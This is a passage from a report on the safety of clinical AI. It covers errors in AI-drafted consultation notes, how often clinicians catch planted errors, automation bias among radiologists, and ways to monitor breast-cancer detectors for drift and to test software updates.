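|---|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's existing record | 32.9% | The record |
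| The clinician saw or measured it but did not say it | 32.0% | The clinician |
| The draft left it out although it was in the transcript | 14.9% | Better drafting |
| The conversation only implied it | 11.2% | The clinician |
| The speakers used a vague everyday word | 2.6% | The clinician |
| The software misheard it | 0.8% | The clinician |
| Other | 5.6% | Unclear |

A language model assigned these causes from the transcripts without hearing the audio. It could have missed plausible mishearings, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

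Cohen and colleagues then had the software ask questions of up to 20 words, with answers of up to five words. The drafts initially contained 46.9% of the facts in the clinicians' notes. This rose to 48.2% after one question and 48.8% after up to five questions. The gain is small, even though a language model with access to the clinician's finished note answered for the clinician. A real doctor might be busy, mistaken or unwilling to answer, and the researchers did not measure how long answering would take.

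Simple questions, such as yes-or-no ones, achieved nearly all of this gain. About 8% of the questions made the note worse, often because the software asked about something already settled or rewrote the note after an answer that added nothing. A scribe should therefore ask only one or two questions, about facts that could change treatment, and edit only the sentence the answer concerns.

Clinicians can prevent many of these gaps by describing their findings aloud as they examine the patient. If the GP says "a two-centimetre lump in the upper outer part of the left breast", the scribe can record the finding without having to ask about it.

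### Giving the scribe a camera

A camera can capture details that nobody says aloud. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe that used video from smart glasses. Pharmacists wore the glasses while interviewing colleagues, who played patients, about their medicines. The researchers ran the same 100 interviews through the scribe with and without the video.

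| | Video and sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| All details correct | 98% | 81% |
| Medicine names correct | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form correct | 97% | 28% |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Wrong entries | 36 | 52 |

The scribe also saved pictures of the packaging and a full transcript. When the researchers reviewed the ten remaining omissions, they found every missing detail in the pictures or the transcript. But even with the camera, some notes stated errors as fact. One recorded no known allergies for a patient with a prawn allergy, and others gave the wrong strength of a medicine.

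The rooms were quiet, the labels were new and every interview included medicine packages. The researchers had also tuned the instructions using video, which put the sound-only version at a disadvantage. Real patients may forget to bring their medicines or object to being filmed, and the glasses can't help in a telephone consultation.

### Too many flags

Every flag takes time to check, and too many may be no better than none. Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 people to correct German transcripts while listening to the recording once. The participants reduced the error rate by 47% without highlighting, 48% when the software highlighted about 4% of words, and 45% when it highlighted 13% to 21%. With light highlighting, they were more likely to change the marked words, but with heavy highlighting there was no clear sign that the marks guided their edits.

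Even 4% would mean about 90 marks in a consultation of 2,200 words. The volunteers were correcting transcripts under time pressure, so GPs reading a short note might do better. No published trial appears to have tested any of the responses in this section in ordinary clinics. These include marking unclear words, leaving sections blank, linking to evidence and asking questions.

Until there is such a trial, a scribe should flag only errors that could change care, not an unclear word in a remark about parking. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier studies, found that clinically important errors often involve drug names, measurements, left and right, and words such as "not".

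The better solution is to remove the need for a flag. This follows the MHRA's principle of putting design before warnings, which it calls "the lowest level of risk reduction". For a scribe, this could mean testing the microphone before the patient arrives, taking the patient's name and sex from the record, and using a telephone template with no examination section. The MHRA also allows a scribe that isn't a medical device to remind clinicians about potentially missing data, as long as it doesn't recommend anything new. It could display "Does he have any drug allergies?" but probably not "Have you considered eczema?"

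A buyer can check the supplier's approach by running the telephone call about the rash through the product. If the draft note contains a completed examination, with a banner reminder for the GP to check it, the supplier has added a warning when a different template would have solved the problem.

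## Whether clinicians catch the errors

Detectors and scribes both depend on a clinician to catch their mistakes. The MHRA's decision that a summarising scribe is not a medical device is based on the clinician's review. A hospital can measure the catch rate of that review, which is the share of errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. The error counts for scribes don't measure this rate, because they cover unedited drafts.

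### From draft errors to signed errors

Suppose 10% of draft notes contain an important error and reviewers catch 60% of these errors. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 would contain an error, reviewers would correct 60, and 40 would be signed with the error still in them. Both percentages are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to each.

| Catch rate | Signed notes with an error, per 1,000, if 10% of drafts have one | If 5% of drafts have one |
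|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40 |
| 40% | 60 | 30 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 |

If a supplier halves the error rate in its draft notes, the errors in signed notes halve only if doctors check as carefully as before. Suppose the number of drafts with an error fell from 100 to 50 in 1,000, but doctors came to trust the better drafts and caught 20% of the errors instead of 60%. There would still be 40 signed notes in 1,000 with an error. Delegates at an MHRA workshop, cited by Fox and colleagues, worried that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable.

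### Errors planted in drafts

Researchers can measure a catch rate by putting known errors into drafts and counting how many the reviewers correct. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. At that rate, 67 to 75 of the 100 faulty drafts in the example would go out uncorrected.

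The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, contrary to the common view that omissions are harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, repeats that view.

The two can be reconciled. A doctor checking a reply to a patient can usually reread the patient's message, while a GP checking a consultation note has to remember a conversation. The planted-error study doesn't rule out that omissions are harder to catch in scribe notes, and they may well be. But it shows that doctors also miss plainly wrong statements, so a practice can't rely on doctors to catch inventions and needs extra checks for those as well as for omissions.

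Software's ability to catch errors depends much more on the type of error. Fox and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of notes that differed by one error, so guessing would score the faulty note lower in 50% of pairs. Eight versions of the judge did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

Clinicians can miss errors even with the source text on the screen. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to find important facts missing from AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. The clinicians did 75 reviews, with software flagging likely omissions in about half of them.

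| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinician found | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions the clinician found or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Unaided, the clinicians missed half the omissions despite spending over 11 minutes on each summary. A language model had decided what counted as an omission, so the clinicians may have considered some of the omitted facts unimportant. The rise to 60.3% could be due to chance. The 79.0% includes flags that the clinicians may have ignored, so it measures what they were shown rather than what they corrected. The software also flagged invented sentences, but the clinicians edited those sentences at similar rates whether or not they were flagged.

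People do better with simpler errors. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 12 radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, which were noticeable from the surrounding text. Individual rates ranged from 42% to 92%, so one clinician's catch rate is a poor guide to another's.

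Ridiculous errors are also easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe at one clinic turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care. The clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note, after a patient had talked about previous cancer treatment. That line reads like normal medical advice, so a doctor skimming the note could easily have signed it.

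### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists are at risk of automation bias, even though they have the image in front of them and don't have to rely on memory. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments with older computer prompts, readers missed cancers that they had detected unaided.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

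| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch told RSNA, the American radiology society, that he had expected the effect in less experienced readers but was surprised to find it in the most experienced ones.

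These falls are too large to apply directly to a clinic. The baseline for each is reading with a correct suggestion, rather than reading alone, so part of the fall comes from losing helpful advice. A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of taking them from a working detector.

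A 2026 study in Radiology compared mammogram reading with and without AI support. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 with a false negative from the AI and 14 with a false positive (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% without AI (AuntMinnie, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*). Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those cancers less often and more briefly, which may explain the lower sensitivity.

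How much this matters depends on how often the detector misses a cancer. If it misses 10 of 100 cancers, then at the rates in this experiment, radiologists would find about seven of those ten working alone and about four with the AI. To be worth using, the AI would have to help them find more than three extra cancers among the other 90. It evidently can, since screening in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI support. But the benefit goes to women whose cancers the detector marks, and women whose cancers it misses may be worse off than without the AI.

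Experience protected readers better in two later studies than it had in Cologne. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans. When a detector marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans as normal, down from 63.3% without AI. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. The detector's errors here were also false alarms, which a reader can examine and dismiss, whereas a miss leaves no mark to examine.

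The other study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave trainee radiologists risk estimates written by a language model for breast images. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers. Trainees who had completed a breast-imaging placement were about as accurate with misleading estimates as with correct ones. A hospital might therefore let junior staff use a detector only alongside an experienced reader, though the Cologne results suggest that experience doesn't guarantee a reader will catch the errors.

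### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects readers while they are using the AI. Long use might also weaken their own ability to read images, which would show when they work without it.

The study most often cited for this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks polyps during a colonoscopy, then used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after the introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before it and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

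The 95% interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. Critics replied that the workload had risen sharply. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Even with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the software arrived. Loss of skill can't easily explain a drop when the doctors had the software's help, so a change in patients or workload probably accounts for some of the fall. Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

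The finding is still a reason for a screening service to check how well its radiologists read without AI. Once a year, it could have each radiologist read a set of old mammograms unaided and compare the results with that radiologist's earlier ones. The service should start before it introduces the detector so that it has a baseline.

### Reading before seeing the AI result

If radiologists record a decision before they see the software's marks, the software's failure to mark a cancer cannot influence that decision. This adds a step to every examination. Sorting the queue by the software's score can easily defeat the purpose, because anyone reading the bottom of the list already knows that the software found little.

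*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, compared their initial assessments with their decisions after they saw an AI suggestion. Clear automation bias occurred in only about 7% of cases, but the pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even when the AI was right. Reading the image before seeing the AI's output may therefore prevent some errors but also lead readers to dismiss some of the detector's correct marks. For this reason, Detector D's intended-use statement requires the second reader to record why they dismissed a high-scoring region.

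The same order makes sense when a colleague gives the second opinion. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

Coloured maps of the areas that influenced the AI can also reduce biased decisions. In a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the maps reduced junior readers' biased decisions from 41.7% to 20.0% of the manipulated cases. Senior readers still made a biased decision in about one in six, so the maps don't replace an independent first look.

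### Confirming drugs and allergies

For notes, the equivalent is to make the GP enter the facts that are most dangerous to get wrong, rather than approve what the scribe wrote. Allergies and medicines come first because they were the largest group of errors in Fox and colleagues' tests. The scribe could leave the dose of a new prescription blank until the GP enters it, then compare the entry with the transcript.

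A box marked "I have checked the medicines" would probably do much less, because a clinician can tick it without knowing what the medicines are. Corrections also need to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If accepting a draft takes one click and fixing a drug name takes six, clinicians will leave some wrong names in the notes.

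### Time and training

Careful review takes time that a clinic may not have set aside. In one simulation cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a GP with 25 appointments a day would spend nearly two hours editing, which could use up most of the time the scribe was supposed to save. A practice should include review time when it decides whether a scribe is worth buying.

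It is not clear that having more time helps clinicians catch more errors. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although it may have made the bias more severe when it occurred. The experiment had few cases to compare, so it is weak evidence that rushing is harmless.

Tim Cooper, a GP who works for the scribe company Heidi, writes in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the main safety control is a clinician reading the note carefully, and that "almost nobody has been trained to do it". He declares his commercial interest, and the article is sponsored. He is surely right that doctors need to know what errors in the notes look like, but a supplier also gains if people see bad notes as a training problem.

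Training should at least be specific. Fox and colleagues suggest five checks before signing:

- The medicines, doses and allergies match what the patient and doctor said.
- Any examination in the note took place.
- The patient's name and sex are right, unless they came from the record.
- The note includes the diagnosis that the doctor gave the patient.
- Tests and prescriptions recorded as done were not merely proposed.

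A doctor can run through this list in well under a minute. It is based on where the errors occurred, but nobody has yet shown that using it helps doctors catch more of them. A practice could test this by comparing how many errors its doctors catch before and after the training.

### Planted test cases

A hospital can test whether clinicians catch AI errors by planting some, much as airports test security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The hospital should keep the planted errors out of live records and reading lists, where a missed one could harm a patient.

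For a scribe, the practice could book an actor into a GP's ordinary clinic under a test record. The actor describes a breast lump and mentions a sister who had breast cancer at 44. Before the GP sees the draft note, a colleague deletes the mention of the sister and changes the dose of a medicine. The GP reviews the note at the usual time, along with that morning's other notes. The GPs should know that such tests happen, but not when. For a detector, the service could assemble old mammograms, including some with cancers the software missed, and have radiologists read half of them with the software's output and half without.

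A test with few planted errors gives an imprecise catch rate. If GPs catch 12 of 20, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, it runs from 50% to 69%. Small practices will need to pool their results, and five cases per doctor are too few to rank individual doctors.

Comments from users can't replace this test, because doctors leave no comment when they miss an error or correct it without reporting it. In the American hospital system that Dai and colleagues studied, doctors left written comments on 467 of 50,123 consultations (0.93%).

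Of these remedies, having the clinician read the image before seeing the AI's answer is best for images, and making the GP enter doses and allergies is best for notes, because both stop clinicians from passively accepting a wrong answer. The evidence for both is indirect, but a hospital could test whether they work in its own clinics by planting cases with known errors.

### Responsibility for a signed note

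Most clinicians seem to accept that whoever signs is responsible. The cardiologists say so without qualification, and junior doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* expected to review and approve every AI-written note themselves.

The argument against leaving responsibility with the signing doctor is that, if doctors typically miss a large share of planted errors, blaming one doctor won't protect the next patient, because another would probably have missed the error too. The signing doctor also controls very little of what produced the error. The supplier chose the model and the template that prompts it to record an examination that never happened, and the hospital decided how many patients to book and how much time to leave for checking.

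Defenders of individual responsibility reply that the clinician was in the room and knows the patient. This argument is strong for notes, because only the GP knows what the lump felt like, and no supplier can tell from a recording whether the GP examined the correct breast. People would also probably read notes even less carefully if no one person was responsible for them. The argument is much weaker for images, since a radiologist reading screening mammograms has usually never met the woman.

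The reply shows why the clinician must be responsible for reading the note, but not why no one else should share responsibility. A doctor who signs a full page after three seconds has failed at something within their control. If the doctor read the draft properly and still missed that the scribe had left out the sister's cancer, the hospital should ask how often its other doctors miss such omissions, and the supplier should explain why the scribe made the error. Contracts and safety cases can assign those duties in advance, with a named person at the hospital responsible for the catch rate and one at the supplier for the error rate.

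## Monitoring a cancer detector in use

A detector can get worse after launch even if its software doesn't change, because the X-ray machines and the women who attend change over time. Manufacturers are legally required to watch for this, but the hospital holds the images, the readers' decisions and many of the later diagnoses. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the Royal College of Radiologists, is the main British guide to the hospital's share of the monitoring. It covers imaging devices such as specialised detectors, but not language models.

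The College wants each hospital to make one named person responsible for monitoring. It divides the work into people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool handles every relevant image promptly) and product (whether it finds what it should). Since October 2024, British regulations have also required an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-ray images. The inventory lists each product's maker, name and version, and the years in which the hospital installed the product and its current version. A hospital should also record the exact date of every update to the detector and to each X-ray machine, because a year is too vague to help explain a change in one week's figures.

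Each hospital has to set its own audit frequency, sample sizes and alarm limits. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of the research, found that public agencies such as the FDA stress that monitoring is important but offer little advice on how to do it. The schedule and limits below are therefore examples for a service that screens 20,000 women a year.

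| When | What the service checks | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Scores and flag rates on local images | What is normal for each X-ray machine |
| Daily | Missing results, delays and software versions | Technical faults and unannounced updates |
| Weekly | Flag and rejection rates | A change in the images or the patients |
| Monthly | Disagreements with human readers | Types of finding that the detector gets wrong |
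| Yearly | Cancers, including those diagnosed later | Sensitivity, overall and by subgroup |

### Why cancer outcomes come too late

Suppose 100 of the 20,000 women screened that year had cancer and the detector flagged 80 of them. Its observed sensitivity would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. If the figure dropped to 70% the next year, the service still couldn't rule out chance. The figure would also be old, because English women attend screening every three years and some cancers missed in December 2026 will not come to light until early 2030. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the software.

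Even tens of thousands of examinations can leave it unclear whether AI software improves cancer detection. *Prospective post-marketing surveillance of AI for breast cancer screening in clinical practice* (Byng, Bunk and colleagues, 2022) compared 23,453 examinations read with Vara's software and 37,019 read without it at six German screening units. The odds of detecting a cancer were 11% higher with the software, but the 95% interval ran from 6% lower to 31% higher.

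The flag rate is available straight away. The service examines about 385 women a week, so a detector that normally flags 10% of them produces 38 or 39 flags. If only chance is at work, the weekly count should nearly always fall between 21 and 56. If a change to the X-ray machines raises the rate to 16%, the detector will produce about 62 flags a week, which is above that range, so the change will stand out within a week.

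### A baseline before launch

The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that starts in *shadow mode*, in which the software analyses every image but clinicians don't see the results. In its example, the software detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The auditors count the confirmed cases that the software flagged but the original report missed, and divide that number by the total number of confirmed cases. The result is the largest share of cases that the software could have helped radiologists catch, since they might have dismissed some of its flags.

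*A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month silent run in South Birmingham, where a breast-screening detector called Mia worked alongside the usual two readers. The readers recalled 416 women, of whom 78 had cancer. With 78 cancers, a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so even a long silent run gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity.

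Eight weeks is long enough to measure the flag rate, because about 3,100 examinations can estimate a rate of 10% to within about one percentage point. To measure sensitivity, the service can add several hundred past cancer cases with full follow-up, preferably from the machines it still uses. The baseline should record, for each machine, the spread of scores, the flag rate, the rejection rate and the processing time. It should also record the women's ages and how many are attending for the first time, so that the service can later tell whether its patients have changed.

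Before launch, the hospital should also question the supplier. These questions are adapted from the College's checklist:

- How has the detector performed at other UK sites since they started using it, and on which data?
- How does the company look for drift, and will it send us processing times, failure rates and flag rates?
- How does performance differ by age, ethnicity and deprivation?
- How does the company investigate a cancer that a customer says the detector missed?
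- Does it collect incidents from all its customers and tell the others about them?
- How will we hear about an update, and does the company retest the detector after one, or when a customer gets a new scanner?
- If another company's platform delivers the results, which company produces the monitoring data?

The hospital should also ask for the raw score of every examination, because flags alone would not show cancer scores drifting down towards the threshold.

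### Daily and weekly checks

Each morning, a short program can compare the number of examinations sent to the detector the day before with the total of results, rejections and failures. It should also check how long the results took. In London, Kelly and colleagues measured a median of 18 minutes from screening to the detector's result, and about two days to the first human reading. A queue for the detector can delay its result past that reading. In DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, the consultant Sergey Morozov warns that results sometimes arrive after the radiologist has finished the report.

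The service should also send the detector the same 20 stored mammograms every morning. If their scores change by more than the supplier says is normal, somebody has probably changed the software or its settings. This test can't detect a change in the X-ray machines, because it doesn't use new images.

The weekly flag rate covers that gap. The weekly rejection rate is the share of examinations the detector hands over to a human because it can't process them or they are outside its intended use. If the detector normally rejects 2%, or about eight a week, 20 in one week suggests a fault such as a wrong machine setting.

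The service needs to calculate both rates separately for each machine, because Blum and colleagues found that one detector's performance varied considerably across three mammography machines. But if the service has four machines, each produces only about 96 examinations a week. A machine's weekly flag rate can then vary from about 1% to 19% by chance alone, so a rise to 16% on one machine could go unnoticed for weeks.

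### Adding up small changes

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small changes by adding them up from week to week. It keeps two running totals, one for rises and one for falls:

$$S_i^+ = \max(0,\; S_{i-1}^+ + x_i - \mu_0 - k)$$

$$S_i^- = \max(0,\; S_{i-1}^- - x_i + \mu_0 - k)$$

Here $x_i$ is this week's flag rate and $\mu_0$ is the baseline rate. The chart subtracts a small allowance, $k$, each week so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. Both totals start at zero and can't go below it. The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds a limit, $h$. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), common choices are half a standard deviation for $k$ and four for $h$.

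With 385 examinations a week and a baseline of 10%, the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points, so $k$ is 0.75 and $h$ is 6. In this invented example, the true rate rises to about 12% in week 3:

| Week | Flags | Flag rate (%) | Rate minus 10.75 | Running total for rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 10.6 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 9.1 | −1.65 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 11.9 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 44 | 11.4 | 0.65 | 1.80 |
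| 5 | 49 | 12.7 | 1.95 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 45 | 11.7 | 0.95 | 4.70 |
| 7 | 48 | 12.5 | 1.75 | 6.45 (alarm) |

No single week looks unusual, since even 49 flags is well below the weekly limit of 56. The running total passes 6 in the fifth week of the change.

A lower limit catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms. These averages assume that weekly rates vary only by chance:

| Limit $h$ | Average time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise to 11.5% | Time to detect a rise to 13% |
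|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 59 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 6 | 168 weeks | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 7.5 | 465 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |

If each chart gives a false alarm every 168 weeks on average, a service that tracks two rates on four machines has eight charts and can expect a false alarm about every 21 weeks. In practice, rates also vary more than chance alone would explain. Kelly and colleagues saw rates differ markedly from week to week in London, so a service should calculate the standard deviation from its own baseline weeks.

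The CUSUM chart should supplement the simple weekly limit. A jump to 16% adds 5.25 to the chart's running total in the first week, just short of an alarm, but it triggers the weekly limit of 56 flags immediately.

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tried the method on breast cancer detection with stored mammograms from Emory University. They tracked the share of examinations that the model called negative, a measure that can be calculated without knowing the diagnoses. The chart detected an abrupt change of 1.5 standard deviations after five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms.

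That was a large change. If a detector reads 40 examinations a day and flags 10% of them, 1.5 standard deviations is about 7 percentage points. The result is encouraging for sudden faults but doesn't show how quickly a working clinic would notice a gradual one. Prathapan has also presented a tool, AIM-CU, that calculates the chart's settings from the false alarm rate a user will accept.

### Finding out what changed

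An alarm shows only that the rate has probably changed. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports what an expert group convened by the MHRA said about the possible causes. It distinguishes *covariate drift* (a change in the inputs), *target drift* (a change in how common the disease is or how people label it) and *concept drift* (a change in the relation between the inputs and the disease). For a mammography service, it also helps to separate changes in the images from changes in the patients.

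| What changed | Example | Type of drift | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The images | A software update changes a machine's contrast | Covariate | A new threshold for that machine, or retraining |
| The patients | More women attend for the first time, or a pause in screening leaves more cancers to find | Covariate, target or both | Often none, apart from planning for more recalls |
| The relation between image and disease | New diagnostic rules count a kind of lesion as cancer that doctors used to call harmless | Concept | A new test against the new definition, and perhaps retraining |

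The type of drift matters because the same rise in flags can call for different responses. If a machine update made healthy tissue look suspicious, the extra flags are mostly false and raising the threshold may help. If more of the women have cancer, many of the extra flags are correct and raising the threshold would make the detector miss cancers.

The College gives an example of changed images, in which a detector's recall rate tripled after an update to the mammography machines. In data from 55,916 past examinations in north-east Scotland, the detector, with a threshold already adjusted for the site, recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the update and 24% to 39% afterwards. The human readers' recall rates barely changed. The researchers set a separate threshold for the updated machines, which brought the detector's overall recall rate to 13.0%. The College describes that rate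 as in line with clinical expectations, but the first human reader recalled only 5.4%.

A chart can also adjust for changes in the mix of patients. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a CUSUM that uses each patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the software is to report a finding, then adds up the evidence that it is reporting more or fewer findings than expected. A breast-screening service could instead use age and whether the patient is attending for the first time, so that an influx of first-time attenders would be less likely to cause an alarm.

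Rotalinti and colleagues suggest checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether people label the disease differently. A screening service can't follow that order, because it may wait years to learn whether performance has fallen. It should start with the images, since comparing each machine's flag rate with the dates of its updates takes less than a day.

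### Monthly disagreements with readers

The Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking how often the software and the human readers disagree. In its example, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, so the hospital reviews the affected cases and monitors more closely until it finds the cause.

Those percentages don't suit mammography. If a detector flags 10% of women and the reader recalls 4%, they must disagree on at least 6% of women, however good both are. In Moscow, radiologists disagreed with a mammography tool in 20.8% of 8,406 feedback responses, according to *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*. Each service should therefore compare its disagreement rate with its own baseline.

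The comparison should use a reader who decided before seeing the software's marks, as the first reader does under the intended-use statement for Detector D. Otherwise, disagreement may fall because readers have started to accept whatever the software marks, and the service might mistake that for an improvement.

The most useful cases each month are the cancers that readers found and the detector did not flag. There may be only one or two, so the service should keep a running list that records the tumour type, breast density, machine and software version for each. Three missed cancers from the same machine within a few months should be investigated even if every chart looks normal.

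### Cancers that everybody missed

If the detector and the reader both miss a cancer, comparing them won't reveal it, and the records will count the detector as correct. This is verification bias, which arises when a patient's chance of being checked for the disease depends on the test result. The College's example audit has this weakness because it counts a case as a true negative whenever the software's result and the radiologist's report are both negative.

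Kelly and colleagues' data show how large the effect can be. They followed women in five NHS screening services for 39 months after their mammograms, and Google's detector looked much worse as they counted more of the later cancers:

| Cancers counted | Number | Flagged by the detector | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening | 876 | about 800 | 91% |
| Also interval cancers | 1,212 | about 884 | 73% |
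| Also cancers found at the next screening | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54% |

The detector and the mammograms are the same in every row. The last figure understates the detector's performance, because some of those cancers were too small to see, or didn't yet exist, at the first screening. Human readers also do badly by this measure, with the first reader reaching a sensitivity of 44%. A service can use any of these definitions, but it must use the same one every year and apply it to the readers as well.

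To find the later cancers, the service has to link its records to a cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from every hospital. A woman who finds a lump may go to a different hospital, and Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could be missing interval cancers. They had to add known cases to match the rates in the national records.

Each year, the service should ask the registry for every breast cancer among the women it has screened, with the date, side and type. It can match each cancer to the detector's stored score and mark, and to the recorded machine and software version. A radiologist should review the mammogram to judge whether the cancer was visible and whether any mark was in the right place. The service must therefore keep the detector's output for at least 39 months, even if the supplier normally deletes it sooner.

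Measuring sensitivity in a subgroup takes even longer because it has fewer cancers. If 10 of the 100 cancers are in women with extremely dense breasts, an estimated sensitivity of 80% in that group has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Services that use the same version should pool their results, and hospitals can use the College's registry of AI tools to find each other.

### Retesting after an update

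A hospital can test an update to the detector much faster by running the old and new versions on the same images. British researchers did this with two consecutive versions of Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial detector. They used 600 cases from PERFORMS, the scheme that tests NHS mammogram readers every year on difficult cases with known diagnoses.

| | Older version | Newer version | Human readers |
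|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.94 | |
| Specificity | 87.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The versions did not differ significantly in AUC or sensitivity. The newer one had a sensitivity of 88.7%, compared with 83.2% for the human readers. The comparison with humans is less reliable than the one between versions, because readers may recall more women when they know they are taking a test with many cancers. No radiologists used the software during the test, so it can't show how they would respond to the new version's marks.

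Testing a new version on a fixed set of cases gives a result within days, but it can't show how the version handles images from a machine not represented in the set. Results for individual cases can also change even when the average stays similar. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 past examinations in Norway.

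| | Gained the top score in the new version | Lost the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 58 | 11 |
| 200 interval cancers | 23 | 24 |

The update was clearly better overall for cancers found at screening, but 11 of them no longer got the top score. At least three of those had looked suspicious to both radiologists. Among the 3,071 women whom readers had recalled unnecessarily, the number with the top score rose from 774 to 963. Radiologists who trusted the new version might find it harder to dismiss those false alarms.

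Measurements can change too. The College describes an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT scans. The old and new versions counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured size differed enough to change the follow-up.

### Accepting an update

A service could keep a fixed test set of 300 past cancers and 3,000 recent routine examinations, all from its current machines. It should add new cases every year and never give the set to the supplier, who could otherwise train the detector on it. Before accepting an update, the service runs both versions on the set and checks four things:

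- The flag rate on each machine stays within one percentage point of the old rate, unless the service has agreed to a new one.
- The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity rules out a fall of more than three points.
- Radiologists have looked at every cancer that the new version no longer flags and found no common feature, such as the same tumour type.
- The supplier can restore the old version the same day.

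Suppose the new version flags 12 cancers that the old one missed, and misses 10 that the old one flagged. Sensitivity rises by 0.7 points (95% interval −2.4 to +3.7), so the update passes the second check. Comparing versions on the same cancers is far more precise than comparing one year's cancers with the next year's. Rejecting any update that misses a cancer the old version flagged would be too strict. That rule would have ruled out the Norwegian update, which flagged 58 cancers that the old version missed and missed 11 that it had flagged.

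After installing the update, the service needs a new baseline, because the old flag rate may no longer be normal.

### Changing a threshold

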